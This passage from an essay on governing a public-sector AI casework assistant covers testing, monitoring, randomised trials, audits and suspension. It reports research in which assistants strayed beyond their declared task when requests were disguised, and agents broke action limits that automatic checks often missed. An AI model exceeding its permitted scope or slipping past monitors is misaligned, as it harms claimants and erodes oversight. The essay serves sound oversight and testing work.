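The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) offers one way to sort systems. A team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, multiplies the two scores, and compares the result with the level of risk its department accepts. The team should reassess the risks when circumstances change, for example when someone updates the underlying model.

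The scores depend heavily on whether the team measures likelihood per claim or per year. Suppose the assistant leaves a material fact out of 5% of its summaries, and the team scores the impact at 4. For a single claim, a likelihood of 5% scores 2 on the toolkit's scale, which gives a total of 8 out of 25. Over a year of 10,000 claims, at least one such omission is almost certain, so the likelihood scores 5 and the total is 20. A team deciding how much to write should use the yearly figure, because the agency is authorising the system for the whole year.

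Some agencies scale their rules to the sensitivity of the data rather than to the task. At Australia's Department of Finance, the classification of the information determines which AI tool staff may use, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. Staff do not have to disclose routine drafting or summarising that they have reviewed and approved. Rules based on sensitivity protect confidential files, but a claim file is equally confidential whether the assistant summarises it or proposes refusing the claim, so the agency also needs rules based on the assistant's function.

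Any sliding scale also gives agencies a reason to underrate the risk of their own systems. Around the April 2026 deadline for US safeguards, the Department of Energy took two of Microsoft's Copilot products out of the high-impact category, which exempted them from the requirements, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. In July, Customs and Border Protection did the same with a mobile identity tool for travellers. It gave no reason and deleted the details it had already published about safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said "the file gets thinner" when the department decides a system is less risky.

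Some of these downgrades may have been correct, but an agency that moves a system to a lighter set of duties should have to publish its reasons and leave the old entry online. For the grants assistant, the agency would have to explain why a mistake in a summary could no longer cause someone to lose her home.

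## Checking that the system keeps to its declared task

Even with a published declaration of what the grants assistant may do, the agency has to check whether the assistant and officials keep to it. The agency can test the assistant before launch, monitor it in use, and compare claims that officials handle with and without the assistant.

### Tests before launch

In *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, Zhou (2026) treats advice beyond a feature's "declared functional scope" as a risk to test for, even if the advice is correct. An assistant authorised only to summarise fails such a test if it proposes a refusal, whether or not refusal is the right outcome.

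The agency should run the tests on closed claims, using the same prompt and tools that officials will use. Some requests should fall within the task ("Summarise claim 4471") and others outside it ("Would you refuse this one?"). The agency needs both kinds because an assistant that turned down every request would never go beyond its task but would be useless.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) set up 21 assistants with narrow purposes, such as helping bank customers. They measured the share of requests within its purpose that each assistant accepted and the share outside it that each refused, then combined the two into a score out of 100 that is low if either share is low. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 97 and GPT-5 scored 89, while three smaller commercial models scored between 60 and 80. One of these, GPT-4o mini, refused most requests outside its purpose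 but also refused 35% of those within it.

Newer models may well do better on this test, but a high score is not much reassurance. The improper requests were exam questions on unrelated subjects, which are fairly easy to recognise. When the researchers reworded them to look relevant, GPT-5's refusal rate fell from 98% to 63%. An official who wants a likely outcome asks about the same claim, in much the same words, as when she wants a summary, so her request is harder to recognise as improper.

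One failure to keep to the task can also lead to more. After Llama 3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, had answered one disguised request, its refusal rate for others fell from 69% to 3%. The agency should therefore test whole conversations as well as single questions.

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) generates such conversations automatically. It borrows from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many generated inputs to see which make it fail, and uses simulated users to produce the inputs. The researchers distinguish four things a user may want, such as information or a piece of writing, and four ways of going about it, such as being sociable or redirecting the conversation. Each role they tested has four rules, so there are 64 combinations of aim, approach and rule. Language models write scenarios for combinations not yet tried, play the user, check that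 the user stays believable, and judge every reply. Each test of 240 conversations covered at least 89% of the combinations, compared with 39% to 69% when a model simply invented difficult users.

Failures were concentrated where the rules required the model to withhold help that the user wanted. As a tutor, Qwen3-32B clearly broke its rule on academic integrity in 83.6% of conversations. The three models tested were fairly small, so these rates may not apply to the model in a new casework assistant, but the pattern probably will. That is a problem for the agency, because suggesting a case's likely outcome is the kind of help that a hurried official wants and the declaration forbids.

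The agency could turn each prohibited output into a rule and test the assistant in conversations with simulated staff. One simulated official might have twelve claims left at half past four and ask which are obvious refusals. Another might chat about the weekend before asking what the assistant really thinks of the claimant's story. These conversations need not be long, since the first breach in the researchers' tests came between the second and fifth turn on average. However, the researchers stopped every conversation after eight turns, so they could not have found problems that take longer to develop.

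A person should check some of the automated judgements. The judging model agreed with human reviewers 76% of the time, about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. That is a respectable result for the model, but it also shows people read the same rule differently. If two of the agency's reviewers disagree about whether "Savings above limit" is a breach, the declaration needs a clearer example.

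If an assistant can act, the agency has to test what it does as well as what it writes. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 web tasks, with and without limits on what they were allowed to do. Depending on the model, an estimated 13% to 66% of the runs with limits included a violation. The models' ability to complete the tasks varied separately from how well they kept to the limits, so an agency cannot assume that a more capable model will commit fewer violations. Automatic checks alone found violations in only 4% to 32% of runs. Another model found the rest by reading the whole record of a run, which is a good reason not to rely on a few automatic checks.

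### Monitoring the assistant's output

Once the assistant is in use, software can search every summary for evaluative words such as "ineligible", "unconvincing" or "refuse". This check is easy to run, but it produces false alarms when the assistant quotes a letter containing one of these words, and it misses hints. For example, "The balance is €2,300 and the limit is €2,000" contains no evaluative word but suggests a refusal.

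Someone therefore also has to read a random sample. If a reviewer reads 150 summaries and finds no breach, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all its summaries contain one. (After *n* clean results, the highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*.) But a rate just under 2% would still affect nearly 200 of the year's 10,000 claimants. To find omissions, the reviewer must also compare each summary with the file, which takes much longer.

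Comparing the assistant's logs with its permissions is easier, because software can check every action instead of a sample. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) offers one way to score agents on this. An agent can earn 0.3 for using the necessary tools, 0.3 for avoiding others, 0.2 for staying within the permitted data and 0.2 for not repeating itself. A grants agency should count any forbidden action as a failure rather than use this score as a pass mark, though the score may be fine for comparing agents. This is because an assistant that did its work perfectly but also emailed a refusal without permission could still score at least 0.7.

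The agency should also review requests that the software blocked. A blocked attempt to send a letter harms nobody, but it may mean that the assistant is going beyond its declared task or that an official has been asking it to. A recommendation inside a permitted note will not show up in the logs, so the agency still needs to read the sample.

### Monitoring what officials do

Managers can also track how often officials accept proposals, override them or edit drafts, and how long they spend on files, but all of these figures are ambiguous.

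| Measure | Worrying result | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Officials accept 99% of proposals | The proposals are nearly always right | Whether officials catch planted errors in practice claims |
| Override rate | Overrides fall from 6% to 1% | The supplier has improved the model | The error rate before and after the update |
| Edit rate | One official changes nothing in 400 letters | She enters her reasons so clearly that the drafts need no changes | A sample of her letters against the files |
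| Reading time | Two minutes on a 46-page file | She spoke to the claimant that morning and already knew the file | Which pages she opened on earlier days |

Long reading times can mislead too. A file may stay open on the screen while the official has lunch.

The rate at which a person's decisions match a system's recommendations can be a poor measure of how much that person relies on the system. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a risk assessment tool recommended either releasing people on their own signature or requiring cash bail. Researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw the recommendation. The judge's decisions matched it in 75.5% of those hearings, and in 69.9% of the hearings where it was hidden. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by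 only about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, and did not measurably improve the accuracy of the decisions.

That trial was in one county, but Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The biased advice in Wilson's hiring experiment swayed people far more, perhaps because experienced judges trust their own views more than online participants do. Grants officers could resemble either group, so the agency has to measure how much AI advice sways its own staff.

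If the assistant only summarises, officials have no proposal to accept or override, so there is no agreement rate. The agency can still see which pages officials open, but to find out whether the summaries are changing decisions, it needs a comparison like the one in Dane County.

### A randomised comparison

Suppose the case-management software picks half of new claims at random. Officials receive a summary for these and work from the file alone for the others. After 200 claims in each group, they have granted 60% of the claims with summaries and 52% of those without. Because the selection was random, the two groups should otherwise be similar. The gap of 8 percentage points is therefore due to the summaries, to luck, or to both.

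The standard error measures how much such a gap would typically vary by luck:

SE = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the true effect runs from about −2 to +18 points. If the summaries made no difference at all, a gap this large in one direction or the other would still appear about one time in ten. The agency should not conclude that the summaries matter, or that they don't.

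It needs more claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level, the number required in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.08² ≈ 600.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. At 40 claims a day, 1,200 claims would take 30 working days. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of claims needed, so detecting a difference of 4 points would take about 2,400 claims per group and six months. The agency should fix the number of claims in advance, because a manager who checks every Friday and stops at the first large difference will often stop at one that arose by chance.

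Even a real gap would not show which decisions are better. Experienced officials could check by deciding a sample of the claims again from the full files, without knowing which had summaries. This is easier for grants than for bail, because most of the evidence about savings and rent is in the file whatever the official decided. In a bail case, nobody can observe what a person would have done if the judge had released her on different terms.

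Equal grant rates also would not prove that the summaries had no effect. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score predicting the risk that a child would enter foster care. The score did not change the overall rate of investigations, but it led the teams to investigate more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health. A grants agency should therefore compare grant rates for particular kinds of claim, such as those in which the claimant says that some of the money belongs to a relative, as well as the overall rate.

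The Colorado trial also provides some of the best evidence that a recommending tool can help. Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The effect on a broader index of harm only just met the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.046). The teams had about five members, heard details of the new report that the algorithm did not use, and had to agree on a decision. An official who has to decide ten claims alone in a day may not do as well.

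Two details of the trial are worth copying. The researchers assigned households, rather than individual reports, to groups, so a family that was reported again stayed in the same group. They also checked the teams' notes and found that the teams had consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Without such a check, an agency that found its summaries had no effect could not tell whether they were harmless or nobody had read them.

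Officials will know which claims have summaries and may read more carefully during a trial, so the result may understate the summaries' effect in ordinary use. The declaration also gives claimants five working days to correct the summary before a refusal. If only the group with summaries gets this chance, the trial will measure the effect of the corrections too. The agency should compare officials' intended decisions as they stood before the claimant responded, and give claimants without summaries an equivalent chance to respond to the official's own notes.

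### When withholding the tool is fair

Some claimants would object to a computer deciding at random how the agency handles their claims. But giving everyone a summary without testing it is an experiment on all of them, and the agency will learn much less from it.

Withholding the assistant from some claimants is fair if nobody yet knows whether it helps, and if those claimants get the full ordinary process. In Colorado, the teams discussed families without a score as they had before the trial, and the tool became available for everyone afterwards. The grants agency would have to keep enough staff to read the files handled without the assistant properly. If it had already cut posts because of the expected savings, the comparison group would get a worse service than claimants had before the assistant was introduced, and the assistant would look better than it is.

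Claims without summaries should not wait longer than claims with them, and someone facing eviction this week should get whichever process is faster. The agency should tell all claimants about the trial. It should appoint someone outside the grants team to check the results partway through and, under a strict rule set in advance, stop the trial if one group is clearly getting worse decisions. The agency should then reconsider the refusals in that group.

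Once there is good evidence that the assistant prevents wrongful refusals, withholding it to get a more precise estimate becomes hard to justify.

### Local Law 144: what happens when users decide whether they are covered

An agency that checks its own work has a reason to be lenient, so outside auditors also matter. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly independent audit of certain hiring tools for race and gender bias, publish the results, and notify applicants. The law is relevant here because whether it covers a tool depends on what the tool does in the decision, although the audits do not test whether the tool keeps to a declared task.

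The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this definition, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit, because the other says its recruiters give more weight to the interview.

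For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Nobody outside the companies can tell from these figures how many employers are breaking the law. An employer with no published report may be breaking it, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count. The researchers call this "null compliance".

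Some employers have used the exemption. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several clients of one adviser set audits aside after the final rules appeared in April 2023, saying that people were involved enough in their decisions. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for all public audits up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, which is few for a city with so many employers.

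The state's Comptroller, its chief auditor, then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI, a consultancy that advises employers on the audits the law requires, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

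All 32 companies had published an audit, so the problems came from employers that had at least tried to comply. The review did not cover employers that had decided the law did not apply to them. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for possible violations beyond those raised in complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it was unlikely to find such evidence without looking.

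A grants agency can avoid null compliance by requiring a declaration for every system that handles a claim file, no matter how little influence its managers think the system has. If an auditor then finds a system without a declaration, she knows someone has broken the rule.

### Audits of AI inventories

An auditor also needs a complete list of systems to check, and government lists have often been wrong. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 agencies for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Five gave comprehensive information on every use, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

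In February 2024, GAO looked more closely at cybersecurity in the Department of Homeland Security. The department had listed two AI uses, but its officials said that one was not AI. The department's process for reviewing entries did not check whether they were correctly described as AI.

Agencies also leave some AI uses out of their inventories. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024 and published its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. According to ExecutiveGov, officials believed they had nothing to report for the first three of those years. Yet in 2024 a senator asked why the agency had not listed certain uses, even though it had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in loan programmes.

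The Comptroller's follow-up audit found that New York City still has no complete inventory of its AI systems and relies on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Some of the city's risk assessments are voluntary. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to examine the tools and take complaints from the public. By September the city had budgeted for six posts but announced little else.

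Even an accurate inventory is only a starting point for an audit. The FBI classed its summarising tools as low-impact in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. That may be correct if the tools summarise training manuals, but is much more doubtful if they summarise witness interviews. An auditor would have to look at the tools in use to see what they summarise.

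For the hardship scheme, she could start by listing every account that uses the payment and email systems, instead of asking managers which AI tools they have. She could then compare the declaration with the assistant's permissions, check a sample of its notes, which she should choose herself, against the files, and watch a few officials decide claims.

### Which changes need a new authorisation

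All these checks apply only to the version the agency tested. Zhou points out that a new model, an edited prompt or an updated collection of documents can change an assistant's behaviour without visibly changing the program's code. An IT department that records only software releases would miss all three kinds of change.

| Change | Example in the hardship scheme | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
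| New permission | The assistant may send acknowledgements | New authorisation, after testing what the email tool triggers |
| New type of output | A "likely outcome" line | New authorisation, with tests of whether the line sways officials |
| New group of users | Appeals staff start using the summaries | New authorisation, because they need different facts from the file |
| New model | The supplier replaces the language model | All launch tests again, then the owner signs the declaration again |
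| New prompt | "Keep summaries under 200 words" | All launch tests again, with particular attention to omissions |

The first three change the authorised task. A new model doesn't change the declared task, so the agency doesn't need to write a new declaration. It does need the owner to sign again, because her earlier approval relied on tests of a different model.

The owner should keep the original test questions and add to them when something goes wrong. She should compare each new set of results with the results at launch, not just with those from the previous version, because ten small edits to a prompt could each make the summaries slightly worse while each version looks acceptable beside the one before.

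### Who can suspend the assistant

Under the declaration, the head of Hardship Grants can switch the assistant off, but she is also responsible for the backlog, which gives her a reason to leave it on. The agency should therefore let someone else, such as the head of internal audit, suspend it without her agreement. The security team should be able to cut off its access at any hour, and any official should be free to stop using it on a claim and report a fault. In the EU, a market surveillance authority can intervene if it decides that a provider has wrongly classed a system as exempt.

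An agency can suspend a system more easily if it has agreed the reasons beforehand. It should suspend the assistant at once if the assistant issues an unauthorised payment or letter, or if its rate of material omissions exceeds the limit in the supplier's contract. Without an agreed limit, managers who saw a result like the 22% failure rate in the Home Office's checks would have to argue about whether it justified suspension while claims were waiting. The assistant should restart only if whoever suspended it agrees, and the owner should record what has changed.

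The agency also has to be able to work without the assistant. If summaries save 20 minutes per claim, switching them off adds more than 13 hours of work a day, the work of nearly two full-time officials. Officials who have relied on summaries for a year may also have become slower at finding what they need in a file. Continuing to handle a small random share of claims without the assistant would keep them in practice and provide a comparison group.

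### Claims the agency has already decided

Suppose an auditor finds that the "likely outcome" line has been appearing without authorisation for three months. In that time officials have decided 2,500 claims and refused 1,000 of them. Switching the line off protects future claimants but does nothing for the 1,000 people already refused.

The agency first has to know which claims were affected, so its logs must record the model version and prompt used for each one. It should keep the original summaries, since a new one might not contain the same mistake. It should then review the refusals before the grants. Some of the grants may have been wrong too, but taking money back from people who have already paid their landlords would make them suffer for the agency's mistake.

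A refusal may have been right even if the system produced an unauthorised output, so an official who did not make the original decision should read the file without the summary and decide whether the claimant qualified. Reviewing 1,000 files at half an hour each would take 500 hours. The agency could begin with a random sample of 100, but even if it found no wrong refusals, as many as 3% of the 1,000 refusals, or about 30, could still be wrong. It should therefore write to everyone it refused during those months, explain what happened, and offer a review even if the deadline for an appeal has passed. If the law does not let the agency reopen a decision itself, it should tell claimants which body can.

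Waiting for people to appeal would not be enough, because the agency would correct only the cases that people challenged, as with Robodebt. If a refusal was wrong because a summary left out a claimant's letter, the agency should check other claims for the same fault, including those of people who never complained.
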